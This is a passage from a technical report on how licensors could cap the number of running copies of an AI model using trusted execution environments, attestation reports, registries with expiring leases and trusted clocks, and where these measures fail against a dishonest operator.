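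Fourteen applications, or 19%, were open to cloning. Eleven of these had no protection against any kind of forking. The other three used monotonic counters, which stopped rollback but not cloning. Seven of the eleven sealed no state, so they could not be rolled back, but they could still be cloned.

The ratings vary greatly by type of application:

| Type | Surveyed | Open to cloning | Protected | Cloning not applicable |
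|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases and key-value stores | 14 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Various applications | 11 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Key and password management | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Private search | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Blockchains | 15 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Machine learning | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Networking | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Data analytics | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 72 | 14 | 12 | 46 |

The 19% is therefore a share of all the applications, including 46 for which the researchers considered cloning irrelevant. Of the 26 where it mattered, more than half were vulnerable. Eleven of the 12 protected applications relied on a trusted third party, usually a blockchain. The twelfth reserves every monotonic counter on the machine when it starts. A clone cannot start because no counters are left, but this also prevents every other application on the machine from using one.

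A system rated "protected" may still be vulnerable to cloning. *The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) examined 29 blockchain systems that use TEEs and found previously undocumented cloning attacks on three production-ready platforms. The survey lists one of those three as protected by a trusted third party, in both its original and 2026 versions. On another, enclaves compete to propose the next batch of transactions, and an operator could improve its chances by running more enclaves. This resembles the licensing problem because the platform gave each enclave its own chance but had no reliable count of the enclaves.

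In most of the survey's 14 cases, cloning harms users by giving them a worse service than they expect. A cloned database can show two users different versions of the same data, and a cloned privacy service can hide each user's requests among fewer others. In a licensing dispute, however, the service works as users expect and the licensor bears the loss. Briongos and colleagues tested no licence meter, so their percentages do not measure how often one would fail.

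### Would a meter make a model open to cloning?

None of the seven machine-learning systems in the survey was open to cloning. This probably reflects what those systems do, so it offers a licensor little reassurance. Wilde and colleagues describe a class of stateless enclaves, whose output depends only on the current input and perhaps on fixed data such as a signing key. A program that only answers queries with a fixed set of weights is stateless in this sense. A second copy gives the same service as the first, and neither keeps a changing record that could differ from the other's. This does not explain all seven results, since two of the systems use monotonic counters to guard against rollback and so must keep some changing state.

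Adding a meter gives the program a changing record, the count. If that count is purely local, the metered model would seem to meet the survey's own criterion for being open to cloning, because the operator could meaningfully exploit a split in the enclave's state to get more answers than the licence allows. This is an inference that the survey did not test. Both versions of the survey support it with a general example, in which an attacker forks an enclave to evade a password manager's limit on guesses. Signal's calculation also supports it.

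One of the surveyed systems, *SafeKeeper* (Krawiecka, Kurnikov and colleagues, 2017), is a reason for caution. It protects a website's passwords even from the website's operator. An enclave combines each password with a secret key before the website stores the result. An operator trying to guess a password must submit each guess to the enclave, which limits the rate of guesses. SafeKeeper therefore enforces a usage limit against the machine's owner, much as a licence meter does. Yet Briongos and colleagues list cloning as not applicable to it, without giving a reason in their table of results.

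The rating thus depends not only on the usage limit inside the enclave but also on whether a second copy can obtain the secret that makes it useful and whether it receives its own allowance. A clone of a metered loader is harmless if it cannot get the model's key or, at least for a query cap, if it must draw its queries from a shared total.

### Other trusted execution environments

Wilde and colleagues studied only blockchains that use SGX, but they expect their findings to apply to other TEEs, which have similar limitations. They state that TEEs in general offer no way to distinguish enclaves that run the same program on the same platform.

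Because TDX has no sealing, an extra confidential virtual machine has to request the model's key itself, unless other protected storage holds a copy of the key. The licensor can then refuse the request if the key service can recognise that it comes from an additional copy of the machine.

The missing limit is a design choice that other hardware need not share. Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026), in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*, present Keyfort, an extension for TEEs on processors that use the open RISC-V instruction set. On these processors, a piece of trusted firmware called the security monitor sets up every enclave, and the operating system has to ask it to do so. With Keyfort, the monitor first counts the enclaves that already have the same measurement. It creates the new one only if

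*n* < *N*

where *n* is the current number and *N* is the number allowed. The default for *N* is 1, so the monitor rejects any second copy. A developer who wants several copies, for higher throughput or as a backup, can set a higher value. The attestation report includes *N*, which lets a remote party check the limit before it sends a secret.

This check is part of a module that also tracks software versions and provides monotonic counters. The module added about 160 lines of code to the monitor and slowed programs by less than 1.5%.

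Keyfort is designed for cars and small connected devices, so it is not ready to use on an AI server, but its assumptions are close to those of a model licence. The attackers it considers include the device's owner, who may want to use a paid feature without paying, and the design trusts only the hardware and the monitor. Each monitor covers only its own device. With *N* set to 4, one machine could enforce a four-instance licence, but an operator with three such machines could run twelve instances unless something outside them limited the total.

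## What attestation shows about the number of live copies

A licensor whose limit covers several machines cannot rely on a counter inside any one of them. It has to judge remotely how many instances are running, and the hardware evidence it can ask for is attestation. Swami (2017), in *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient*, warned that a valid report is only a precondition for trusting an enclave. The paper gives the example of a key-management enclave that takes counter values from a separate security chip and uses each value to encrypt one item. If two copies run at the same time, both are genuine and pass attestation, but they accept the same value and encrypt different items with it, which can destroy the security of the encryption.

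### The fields of a report

Intel calls its signed report a quote. Intel's documentation for the software that produces quotes on SGX servers describes these fields, among others:

| Field | Content | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | A chain of keys that leads back to Intel | Genuine Intel hardware produced the quote |
| Security versions | Patch level of the processor and of the enclave | Known flaws have fixes in place |
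| Attributes | Settings of the enclave, such as debug mode | The protection is switched on |
| MRENCLAVE | Hash of the loaded code | The enclave runs the approved loader |
| MRSIGNER | Hash of the developer's signing key | The code comes from the expected developer |
| Report data | 64 bytes that the enclave chooses | Freshness, and a key that belongs to this enclave |

The signature links the quote to a machine but does not distinguish between clones on that machine, because all enclaves there depend on the same attestation key. Intel issues certificates for a key that is unique to the machine. That key signs a report on the quoting enclave, the Intel system enclave that produces quotes. The report contains a hash of the quoting enclave's attestation key, and the attestation key signs the reports of the application enclaves. MRENCLAVE and MRSIGNER do not distinguish between clones either,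 because all clones share them.

Only the report data can differ between clones. Intel lets the enclave's developer decide what it contains, and the developer also has to provide any protection against the replay of old quotes. The usual protection is a random challenge, an unpredictable number that the licensor sends and the enclave includes in the report data. A quote that contains the number must be newer than the challenge.

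A challenge alone leaves a gap, which Swami illustrates with the same key-management enclave. A dishonest host lets the real enclave answer the challenge and then handles all later requests with its own program outside the enclave. The fresh public key from the provisioning exchange closes this gap, because only the enclave holds the matching private key. The loader can combine the challenge and the public key in one hash:

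*R* = *H*(*c* ‖ *pk*)

Here *c* is the challenge, *pk* is the public key, *H* is a hash function and *R* goes into the report data. The licensor receives *pk* with the quote and repeats the calculation. If the result matches, only the enclave that the quote describes can use the private key.

TDX and SEV-SNP, AMD's competing technology for confidential virtual machines, have a field of the same size for this purpose. Under AMD's January 2025 specification for SEV-SNP, however, the host can request a report on a virtual machine directly from the processor, which then fills the field with zeros. A licensor has to watch for such reports because they still identify the code but contain neither a challenge nor a key.

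Kisand and Randmets list what a successful attestation establishes on Intel hardware, and the number of copies is not on the list.

### Four claims about instances

A licensor might want to use these reports to support four claims:

| Claim | Do attestation reports support it? |
|---|---|
| This instance exists | Yes, for some moment between the challenge and the answer |
| These two reports come from different instances | Yes, if each launch has its own identifier or its own key |
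| This instance is still running | No, once the answer has arrived |
| No other instance exists | No |

**That an instance exists** is the easiest claim to support. If the licensor sends a challenge at time *t*₀ and receives a valid answer at *t*₁, the enclave existed at some moment *t* for which

*t*₀ ≤ *t* ≤ *t*₁

Attestation is reliable only if the hardware is sound, the challenge is unpredictable and the measurement is approved. An AI model's loader attests before it has the model's key, when it cannot yet answer queries and so is not yet an instance. A licensor that wants evidence of a loaded model must challenge the enclave again later, and the loader must be written to answer that challenge only once the model is running.

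On SGX and TDX, the licensor has to use the enclave's own key to tell whether two reports come from different instances. Two different reports are not enough, because one enclave can produce as many as the licensor requests. The approved loader must create exactly one key pair at each start and never store or share the private key. Two public keys then mean two launches. If the loader sealed the private key instead, clones on the same machine could all use it, and several instances would look like one.

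An operator can also produce a second key without running two copies at once, by restarting a crashed instance. However, if the older enclave's private key exists only in memory, and that enclave answers a new challenge after the newer one has answered, both were loaded when the newer one answered.

Attestation cannot establish that an instance is still running, because the evidence is already out of date when it arrives. In *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, a draft standard for confidential virtual machines with GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud, Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, state that an attestation result reflects the system's state only when the hardware collected the evidence. Any later change requires a complete new attestation.

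The attestation result is a signed token with an expiry time. The expiry time limits how long a recipient may accept the token and is unrelated to how long the virtual machine runs. A token issued at noon and valid for an hour is still valid at 12:30, even if the server lost power at 12:01. Repeating the challenge every ten minutes would keep the licensor's knowledge at most about ten minutes old, but each answer would still show only that the machine was running when it answered.

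An instance cap depends on the claim that no instances exist beyond those the licensor knows about. Suppose a licence allows four instances and the licensor receives valid answers from four different enclaves. Those four may be the only ones running, or the operator may have a fifth to which its software never forwards a challenge. No field in an enclave's report depends on whether another enclave exists, so the four reports are the same in both cases, apart from random values. Any rule the licensor applies to them will therefore give the same result.

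More frequent challenges do not help, because every further answer also comes from an instance that the operator allowed to respond. If *m* different instances were running together when they answered, and *n* is the true number at that moment, the reports establish only that

*n* ≥ *m*

The licence requires *n* ≤ *N*, where *n* is the number of live copies and *N* is the cap. If attestation shows five copies running at once under a licence for four, the licensee has breached it. If it shows only four, the licensee may be complying, but five or ten copies could actually be running.

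An attestation report could support a stronger conclusion about the number of live copies if a trusted component that controls every launch included a limit in the report. Keyfort, the RISC-V extension described earlier, does this for a single device. The SGX quote and AMD's report have no field for such a limit.

### Why silence is ambiguous

The same problem arises when an instance stops answering. The licensor receives nothing whether the instance has crashed, the operating system has paused the enclave, or the operator has disconnected the instance from the network while it goes on serving local users.

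Even an honest instance with a working connection can fail to answer a challenge. Intel's Trust Authority, an online service that checks attestation evidence, passes the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's verification service. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Trust Authority returns an error instead of a token. If it is slow, the challenge may expire before the check finishes.

When an instance stops reporting, the licensor can't tell whether it has crashed or is still running. This matters most when the operator asks to replace it. Suppose one of four licensed instances stops reporting. If the licensor allows a replacement and the original is still running, there are five instances. If the licensor refuses and the original has crashed, the operator has only three of the four instances it paid for. Reports from the other three don't help the licensor decide. An instance can report an orderly shutdown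 beforehand, but not a crash. With a lease, the licensor doesn't need to know why an instance stopped reporting, because any instance that fails to renew its lease has to stop.

### Anonymous and identifying attestation

Attestation reports that identify a machine let a licensor count machines, but they also let anyone who collects the reports track that machine. Intel designed its original attestation scheme for SGX, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), to avoid this tracking. EPID uses group signatures, in which each processor has its own private key but one public key verifies signatures from the whole group. A valid signature shows that a genuine processor in the group produced it, but not which one.

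Swami explains how a verifier can still link signatures from the same processor. Each signature contains two values, *B* and *K*, where

*K* = *B*^*f*

Here *f* is the processor's private key, and *B*, called the basename, comes from a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly calculate *f* from *K*. Two signatures that use the same *B* have matching *K* values only if the same processor made both.

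Suppose a licensor receives ten reports, each with a different enclave key. If all ten use the same basename and contain three different values of *K*, they came from three machines, although the licensor does not know which three. If each report uses a new basename, the ten could have come from ten machines or from ten clones on one machine. Even reports with the same basename do not show how many more enclaves are running on each machine, because all enclaves on a machine share its processor's *f*.

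Intel offered both linkable and unlinkable signatures, but Swami argues that the unlinkable ones were not truly unlinkable, because the first 128 bits of the basename always identified the company requesting the attestation. This argument seems too strong, since two signatures match only if the whole basename repeats, and a fixed first part does not make the rest repeat. Swami objects more convincingly that a processor had to reveal a permanent identifier to Intel when it joined the group, and that only Intel's service could decrypt and check the signatures.

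Anonymity also makes it harder to exclude a dishonest machine. In EPID, the revocation manager can list suspicious signatures, and every honest processor must prove that its key produced none of them. The manager cannot always tell whether two suspicious signatures came from the same processor, so it may have to list both, and the list can become very long.

An AMD chip can sign its attestation report with either of two kinds of key. One is derived from secrets unique to the chip, so the signature identifies the chip. The other is derived from a secret seed that AMD keeps for each participating cloud provider, so the signature identifies the provider. The report shows which kind was used. A provider with thousands of customers may have good reason to hide individual chips, but a licensor that wants to limit the number of machines needs the chip's own key or another reliable machine identifier.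 The licensor can require one of these before sending the model's decryption key.

### What each maker's identifiers count

Intel's current attestation scheme for SGX identifies the machine, mainly by its Platform Provisioning ID (PPID). Intel (2020) requires the PPID in every machine's attestation certificate and defines it as unique to a processor package or a platform instance. Intel's current documentation has the same definition. The PPID does not change with security updates. A server with several processors also has a platform instance ID for the whole machine. Intel's library can pass the PPID to the verifier, and Intel suggests using it to check who owns a platform.

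The header of each quote also contains an identifier for the quoting enclave. This identifier is the same in every quote that the enclave produces on the machine, but it partly depends on a value that the owner can set, and it changes if the machine's firmware memory is wiped. Intel made it changeable so that it would not be a true hardware identifier. The attestation key changes with security updates, so a licensor that used either the identifier or the key to count machines could count one machine twice.

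A licensor can use the PPID to cap the number of machines. For example, it can keep a list of four approved servers and refuse to send the model's key to a fifth. Attestation therefore works well for the device limit in the table of licence types. But an SGX quote has no identifier for a single launch, so the licensor still can't tell how many copies each server is running.

Kostal and colleagues' list of TDX claims includes a platform instance ID, which identifies the physical machine, but no value that the hardware generates anew for each launch. So, as on SGX, a licensor has to distinguish virtual machines by the keys in their report data.

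AMD's report also contains a chip ID, unless a setting replaces it with zeros, and a report ID. The processor's firmware generates a report ID for each virtual machine, and it lasts as long as that virtual machine does. Two virtual machines running the same code on the same chip therefore have the same measurement and chip ID but different report IDs. IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft from the body that develops internet standards, uses the report ID to identify an instance and the chip ID to identify a group.

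With SEV-SNP, a licensor can thus use report IDs to tell launches apart without relying on the loader to create a new key each time. But counting these IDs does not give the number of live copies. Restarting one virtual machine six times produces six new IDs, and importing a virtual machine from another server also gives it a new one. A virtual machine whose reports never reach the licensor is not counted.

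For GPUs, NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists a "universal entity ID" for the device, its model name, the challenge and the status of its certificates. NVIDIA returns one overall result for a request and a separate set of claims for each GPU or network switch. These claims describe the hardware, not the models running on it. On the eight-GPU server described earlier, the eight device IDs could come from one copy using all the GPUs or two copies using four each. The claims also do not show whether the operator owns more GPUs.

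| Hardware | Machine or device | Single launch | What a verifier can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | PPID, and a platform instance ID on servers with several processors | None | Machines that sent a report |
| Intel TDX | Platform instance ID | None | Machines that sent a report |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Chip ID, unless masked | Report ID | Chips and launches that sent a report |
| NVIDIA GPUs | Universal entity ID | None | GPUs that sent a report |

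Other fields can look like instance numbers but are not reliable ones. AMD's report includes data that the host supplies at launch, but in this setting the operator controls the host and could supply the same value twice. Kostal and colleagues include the ID that Microsoft's cloud assigns to each Azure virtual machine, which an operator's own server would not have. Each of their tokens also has a unique ID, but one virtual machine can obtain many tokens.

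### How far to trust attestation keys

All of this assumes that only genuine hardware can produce a valid signature. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the service provider responsible for guaranteeing that the hardware's private key has not leaked and that the hardware measures programs correctly. When a model runs on a customer's premises, the operator is the service provider, so the guarantee comes from the party the licence is meant to restrain.

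Physical attacks published in 2025 and 2026 have undermined attestation on some hardware. Intel said in the security announcement discussed earlier that its protections do not cover physical attacks of this type. AMD responded differently to an earlier vulnerability, CVE-2024-21944. According to its specification, AMD added a check of the processor's memory and a flag in the attestation report that shows whether the check has succeeded since the last reset. A licensor can refuse any report without that flag.

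Both makers also tie their signing keys to security versions. After an update, the machine can sign with a new key, and a verifier can require the new version. This helps only when an update can fix the flaw. If the maker considers an attack out of scope and releases no fix, the verifier has no safer version to require.

Intel can revoke the certificate of a machine whose key has leaked, and its verification software then rejects the machine's quotes. If a machine is missing a patch, the software lets the verifier decide whether to accept the quote. A verifier that follows Intel's strict policy accepts only fully patched machines and unexpired certificates, and it needs a reliable clock to check expiry. Revocation depends on someone discovering the leak, and an operator that extracted its own machine's key would have no reason to report it. Revocation also cannot take back a model key that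 the licensor has already sent.

A leaked attestation key makes a count of live copies unreliable in two ways. First, its holder can sign reports for enclaves that do not exist, so the number of valid answers is no longer even a minimum. An operator under a cap gains little from this. Second, the holder can use a false report to obtain the model's key, as described earlier, and run copies outside an enclave, where they never have to answer a challenge. An operator under a cap gains far more from this. A licensor that relies on attestation therefore also needs evidence that the server is physically secure, which the reports do not contain.

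## Capping copies with a registry and expiring leases

An enclave needs the model's key to run the model, so the licensor can enforce the cap when it hands over the key, even though it cannot count instances that never report. A registry records each enclave that receives the key and refuses the key to any enclave beyond the cap. The key comes with a lease, and when an instance's lease expires, the registry can give that instance's place under the cap to another enclave.

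*ReplicaTEE* (Soriente, Karame and colleagues, 2018) describes such a scheme for cloud computing. Cloud providers start and stop copies of a program as demand changes, but an enclave can do little until the program's owner has attested it and sent it secrets, so the owner would have to stay online as long as the program is in use. ReplicaTEE instead has a provisioning service attest the enclaves and send the secrets. The service runs in enclaves on the provider's machines. Automatic provisioning could also make cloning easier, so the owner limits how many enclaves may run at once.

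### How ReplicaTEE admits an enclave

For a licensed model, the licensor takes the owner's part and the operator takes the cloud provider's. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The licensor attests the provisioning service and gives it the loader's measurement, the model's key and the cap. The loader contains the service's public key, so it accepts secrets only from that service. The licensor can now go offline.
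2. The operator starts an enclave and asks the service to admit it.
3. The service attests the enclave, and the two agree on a session key. The service gives the enclave an identifier and records it as attested.
4. The service counts the enclaves it considers to be running. If the count is below the cap, it sends the new enclave the model's key and an end-of-lease time. Otherwise the request waits.
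5. The service records the enclave as running, and only then handles the next request.
6. Shortly before the lease ends, the service sends a later end time. An enclave that has not received one must stop when its lease runs out.

The identifier has three parts:

*id* = *a* ‖ *m* ‖ *H*(*k*)

Here *a* is the application, *m* is the measurement, *k* is the session key and *H* is a hash function. Two clones on one machine have the same *a* and *m*, but each establishes its own *k* during attestation, so they appear as two enclaves and take up two places.

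The operator can ask the service to delete or suspend an enclave. The service cannot check that the enclave has stopped, because the operator could be blocking its messages. It therefore marks the enclave as "to be deleted" or "to be suspended" and goes on counting it until the lease ends. The service admits a new enclave only if

*r* + *s* + *d* < *N*

where *r* is the number of enclaves marked as running, *s* and *d* are the numbers waiting for suspension and deletion, and *N* is the cap.

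The service can also crash after sending the key but before recording that it did. Its replacement then finds the same enclave next in line and sends it the same key again. This does no harm because it doesn't add an enclave.

### A licence for four instances

Suppose the cap is four and leases last ten minutes. ReplicaTEE gives all enclaves the same lease expiry time, so an enclave that starts partway through a period gets a shorter first lease.

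| Time | Event | Places taken | Instances answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | A, B, C and D hold leases until 12:10 | 4 | 4 |
| 12:02 | The operator starts E, which passes attestation but gets no key | 4 | 4 |
| 12:03 | D crashes, and the operator asks the registry to delete it | 4 | 3 |
| 12:10 | D's lease ends; A, B and C continue, and E gets the key | 4 | 4 |
| 12:14 | The network connection to the registry fails | 4 | 4 |
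| 12:20 | All four leases run out | 4 | 0 |

Nothing stops the operator from starting E at 12:02, but without the key it is not yet an instance.

After the crash, the operator has only three instances for seven minutes. If the operator had lied about the crash and D were still answering queries, D would have to stop at 12:10, just as E starts. The registry handles both cases the same way, and the number of instances never reaches five.

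An operator that does not report a crash loses the place for longer. The published renewal routine extends the lease of every enclave marked as running without waiting for a reply, so D would keep its place until someone asked for its deletion.

The outage at 12:14 has no effect if the connection returns by 12:18, in time for the next renewal. If it returns at 12:30, users go without service for at least ten minutes. The operator also cannot replace a crashed instance during the outage, because the replacement needs a key.

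### How long should a lease last?

A longer lease lets instances survive longer outages, but it also delays the replacement of a crashed instance. The registry can renew leases well before they end, which makes this trade-off easier to calculate. Trach, Faqeh and colleagues (2021), in *T-Lease*, tested leases in a storage system that renewed them after a fifth of their length. If a lease lasts *L* and the registry renews it every *i*, an instance that loses contact has a remaining time *t* of

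*L* − *i* ≤ *t* ≤ *L*

A crashed instance keeps its place for the same length of time, provided that the registry stops renewing its lease at once. With *i* = *L*/5, the figures are:

| Lease | Time between renewals | Time left when contact is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 12 seconds | 48 to 60 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 8 to 10 minutes |
| 1 day | 4.8 hours | 19.2 to 24 hours |
| 30 days | 6 days | 24 to 30 days |

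An operator with an isolated network might want the 30-day lease. If one of its four servers then breaks down, the operator could lose a quarter of its licensed capacity for most of a month. The licensor has to wait just as long to end a licence or to retire a loader with a faulty meter. A long lease still keeps the number of instances within the cap if every instance stops on time. The leases in SecureLease expire after a number of uses rather than a set time, so the licensor cannot tell from them when a silent instance has stopped.

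Short leases need not overload the registry. In tests with three storage nodes, ReplicaTEE handled up to 9,800 renewals a second, which would be enough for more than 100,000 instances each renewing every 12 seconds.

### Protecting the registry's own count

ReplicaTEE's provisioning service runs in SGX enclaves, so it is itself vulnerable to the cloning it is meant to prevent. If the operator could split it into two services that worked independently, each could admit four instances, for a total of eight. An old copy of the registry's records would also help the operator, because it might omit an instance that is still running.

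Soriente and colleagues therefore store the records on a separate group of 2*f* + 1 machines and assume that an attacker controls at most *f* of them, such as one machine out of three. A change takes effect once *f* + 1 machines confirm it. Any two sets of *f* + 1 machines share at least one machine, so two conflicting records could both take effect only if a shared machine confirmed both. Trusted hardware in each machine prevents this by numbering the machine's messages and signing only one message for each number. Without such hardware, standard protocols need 3*f* + 1 machines.

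The assumption about *f* is reasonable for the attacker Soriente and colleagues consider, an intruder in a cloud. They argue that storage machines are harder to break into because customers cannot run code on them. They also say the assumption is unavoidable, since no distributed storage is secure if the attacker controls every machine. But the protection fails if the operator owns all three storage machines, because it then controls them from the start. For a model licence, most of the storage machines must belong to the licensor or to a third party both sides trust.

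Briongos and colleagues object that trusted third parties are hard to find in practice and that some of these services themselves need protection from cloning. The objection is weaker here because the licensor wants the cap to hold and can run the registry itself. Even an ordinary database would be safe from cloning by the operator if it ran on the licensor's servers. However, an outage at the licensor would then stop the operator's service.

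### Who admits the registry's machines?

Counting votes among registry machines works only if an attacker cannot add voters. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) describes an "instantiation attack", in which an attacker starts extra instances of a service and can use them to take over a group of replicas. Neither SGX nor AMD's SEV prevents this, so someone or something outside the group must decide which machines belong to it.

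*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) protects enclaves from rollback by having enclaves on several machines keep counters for one another. An administrator sets up a fixed group of these enclaves before any application can use it. After that, according to *ROTE*, an attacker can break the protection only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. An operator that owns all the machines can do this, so the licensor would have to act as administrator and approve every new set-up.

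*Narrator* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2022) replaces the administrator with a blockchain, a public record that many parties maintain and nobody can secretly rewrite. Each enclave in the group has to register there under a hash of its sealing key, which identifies its machine and program. All clones on a machine derive the same sealing key, so they have the same identifier. An enclave stops the set-up if its identifier is already on the blockchain, so the group never has two enclaves on one machine.

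The operator controls the network and could show a new enclave an outdated copy of the blockchain, so an enclave starts work only after the blockchain has confirmed its registration as the first under that identifier. Even if the operator is honest, an enclave that crashes after sending its registration but before the confirmation arrives can never join, because the system cannot distinguish an accident from an attempt to create a second group. Niu and colleagues accept this because set-up happens only once.

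Narrator uses the blockchain only during set-up because confirming a single change can take up to an hour on Bitcoin and several minutes on Ethereum. The paper also found that an attacker could roll back or fork ROTE through its procedure for restarting enclaves, and Narrator uses a corrected version.

Both systems apply the restriction to the enclaves that protect other programs' records, so it does not cap the licensed instances. For a licence, these systems are more useful for protecting a shared query count or the registry's records. Many licensors also do not need the blockchain, because a licensor can be its own administrator. It would mainly help when the operator does not want one company to decide whether the registry may restart.

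### Instances that admit one another

AMES, the system Dang and Chang present in *Autonomous Membership Service for Enclave Applications* (2019), works without a separate registry. They list floating licences without a licence server as one of its uses. The owner takes part only in starting the first instance. After that, the running instances elect a leader, and a new instance can begin work only if the leader and a quorum of the others approve.

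A single directory server would be simpler, but if it failed, no new instance could join. Dang and Chang also reject a replicated directory, because an attacker could split its replicas into isolated groups and send each join request to a group that would accept it.

The leader exchanges regular messages, called heartbeats, with the other instances. If an instance stops responding, the group expels it and ignores its later messages, and the expelled instance eventually shuts itself down. The group sometimes expels a working instance with a slow connection. Dang and Chang accept such mistakes because no protocol can reliably tell a crashed instance from a slow one when messages may take arbitrarily long.

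The group can function as long as

*f* + *i* ≤ ⌊(*n* − 1)/2⌋

where *n* is the number of instances, *f* the number that have crashed and *i* the number that cannot reach enough of the others. A group of four can therefore lose one member, and a group of five can lose two. A small licence is fragile under this rule, because two simultaneous failures among four instances are enough to exceed the limit.

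AMES suits an operator that wants to work without contacting the licensor, but it can let the operator exceed a strict cap. If the group admits a replacement while an expelled instance is still answering local queries, the operator has one instance too many until the expelled one shuts down. A lease that expires at a fixed time avoids this, but only if the instance can check the time.

### Why a lease needs a trusted clock

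ReplicaTEE uses Intel's trusted time function to check whether an enclave's lease has ended. The operating system relays each time reading and can delay it. If a reading of 12:09 arrives at 12:25, an instance whose lease ended at 12:10 will keep running. By then the registry has given its place to another enclave, so five instances are running under a licence for four.

Trach and colleagues designed T-Lease to close this gap, and they list licensing limits on the number of simultaneous enclaves as one use. They require that the registry's record of a lease never end before the instance's own lease does.

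T-Lease measures time with the processor's cycle counter, which is fast to read. The operating system can change the counter's value or speed, but only while the enclave is paused, so T-Lease relies on the counter only between interruptions. Like the timer in S-FaaS, it detects a pause by checking the memory where the processor saves an interrupted thread's state. After a pause, the instance has no reliable measure of how much time has passed, so it must renew its lease before doing anything that depends on the lease.

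A slowed counter could still make a lease last longer. After each interruption, T-Lease checks the counter against a series of six requests for random numbers, because the hardware that generates the numbers runs at its own fixed speed. The requests took from 7,000 to 10,500 cycles, so the check is approximate and leaves some room for manipulation.

Trach and colleagues tested the effect of clocks that are wrong by up to 50% with a program that examines every possible state of a small model of the protocol. The leases remained safe if the registry's version was three times as long as the instance's. Simple arithmetic gives the same factor. On a clock that runs at half speed, an instance's lease of length *L* really lasts 2*L*. On a clock that runs 50% too fast, the registry's lease of length *G* lasts only *G*/1.5. The registry's lease outlasts the other if

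*G* / 1.5 ≥ 2*L*, so *G* ≥ 3*L*

With ten-minute leases, the registry would have to hold a crashed instance's place for up to 30 minutes. If the registry runs on the licensor's own server with an accurate clock, the maximum falls to 20 minutes.

The operating system could also pause an instance between checking its lease and sending its answer. T-Lease puts both steps into one hardware transaction, which the processor cancels if interrupted.

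The rule about interruptions makes T-Lease hard to use over long distances. A renewal request and its reply must both fall within one uninterrupted stretch, because otherwise the operating system could have delayed the reply. Trach and colleagues set the timer interrupts on their test machines to the lowest available rate, 100 per second, and used a setting that skips unnecessary ones. When none are skipped, a stretch lasts at most 10 milliseconds, which is often too short for a round trip to a distant licensor. The registry would probably have to be in the same building, on a machine that the operator does not control.

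T-Lease also cannot support a 30-day offline lease, because the first interruption would force the instance to contact the registry. To enforce such a lease, an instance needs a clock that keeps running through pauses and that the operator cannot slow down, which SGX does not provide.

### Restarts and updates

The registry can limit the number of instances only if it is the only way for an enclave to get the model's key, so the loader must never seal the key. Sealing the lease's end time with the key would not help, since clones on the same machine could unseal both and run until that time.

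The session key must also stay in memory. If the loader sealed it to disk, a clone could decrypt the renewal messages meant for the original, and the two would share one place in the registry. With neither key on disk, every restart creates a new enclave that must apply for its own place.

This makes restarts slower and more dependent on the network than they are with the simple sealed loader described earlier. If a power failure stops all four instances, they still occupy their places in the registry. The operator has to report the loss and wait for the old leases to expire before restarting. An offline lease lets a running instance continue without a connection, but it doesn't let the instance restart after a crash.

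The usage count is different because losing it would give the operator a fresh allowance. Soriente and colleagues suggest that enclaves that limit password attempts record each attempt in the shared storage, so that all copies share one count. A query meter could do the same, and the registry would then enforce both the instance cap and the query cap.

They tested this arrangement with DupLESS, a service that issues encryption keys and limits request rates to stop people from guessing file contents. One instance handled about 330 requests a second and two handled about 600, with no noticeable increase in response time. They estimated that the storage could support roughly 30 instances before it became the bottleneck.

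Updating the loader can also let an operator exceed the cap. Wilde and colleagues point out that SGX leaves updates to the application, so an old and a new version can run at the same time. ReplicaTEE stores one measurement and one cap for each application. If the licensor registered a new loader as a separate application with its own cap of four, the operator could run four instances of each version. The registry therefore has to count both versions against one limit until the last lease on the old loader ends.

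### Moving an instance to another machine

An operator already running every instance its licence allows may still need to move one, for example to repair a server. With a registry alone, it has to stop the old instance and wait for the lease to end before starting the new one. Live migration avoids the wait by transferring the running enclave's state, but the old copy must not keep running afterwards.

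Gu, Hua and colleagues, in *Secure Live Migration of SGX Enclaves on Untrusted Cloud*, make the old enclave responsible for this. A control thread, which runs inside each enclave, carries out the move:

1. It brings the enclave's other threads to a halt and checks this itself, because the operating system could falsely report that they have stopped.
2. It encrypts the enclave's memory with a new migration key and passes the encrypted copy to the other machine.
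3. It attests the new enclave there and opens a secure channel to it. It opens only one such channel, even if several enclaves ask for one.
4. It sends the migration key last, and from then on refuses to let the old enclave resume.

In the final step, which Gu and colleagues call self-destroy, the old enclave's threads wait forever, but nothing is deleted. If someone cancels the move before the old enclave sends the key, that enclave deletes the key and the encrypted copy becomes useless. If the key is lost in transit, neither enclave can run, so the operator loses an instance but the cap still holds.

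The owner takes no part in migrating an enclave, but does take part in saving one and resuming it later. Because a legitimate restart from a saved copy is technically the same as a rollback, the enclave has to get the encryption key from the owner both when it is saved and when it is resumed. This gives the owner a log of every save and resume, which a licensor could use to spot an operator that resumes the same saved copy unusually often.

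This design covers only what is in the enclave's memory. For a large model on GPUs, most of the weights are outside that memory, and the operator may find it easier to start a new instance and wait for a place in the registry.

### Measured costs and newer hardware

The prototypes add little to the running cost of a program, but the tests measure different things and none involved a large language model:

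| System | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReplicaTEE (Soriente and colleagues) | Admitting an enclave, three storage machines | 270 ms, up to 85 per second |
| ReplicaTEE | Renewing a lease, three storage machines | 0.86 ms, up to 9,800 per second |
| ReplicaTEE | Renewing a lease, five storage machines | 0.94 ms, up to 4,700 per second |
| Narrator (Niu and colleagues) | Recording a change, five machines on a local network | 3 to 8 ms, about 6,000 per second |
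| AMES (Dang and Chang) | Running a program with the membership service | 5 to 16% overhead |
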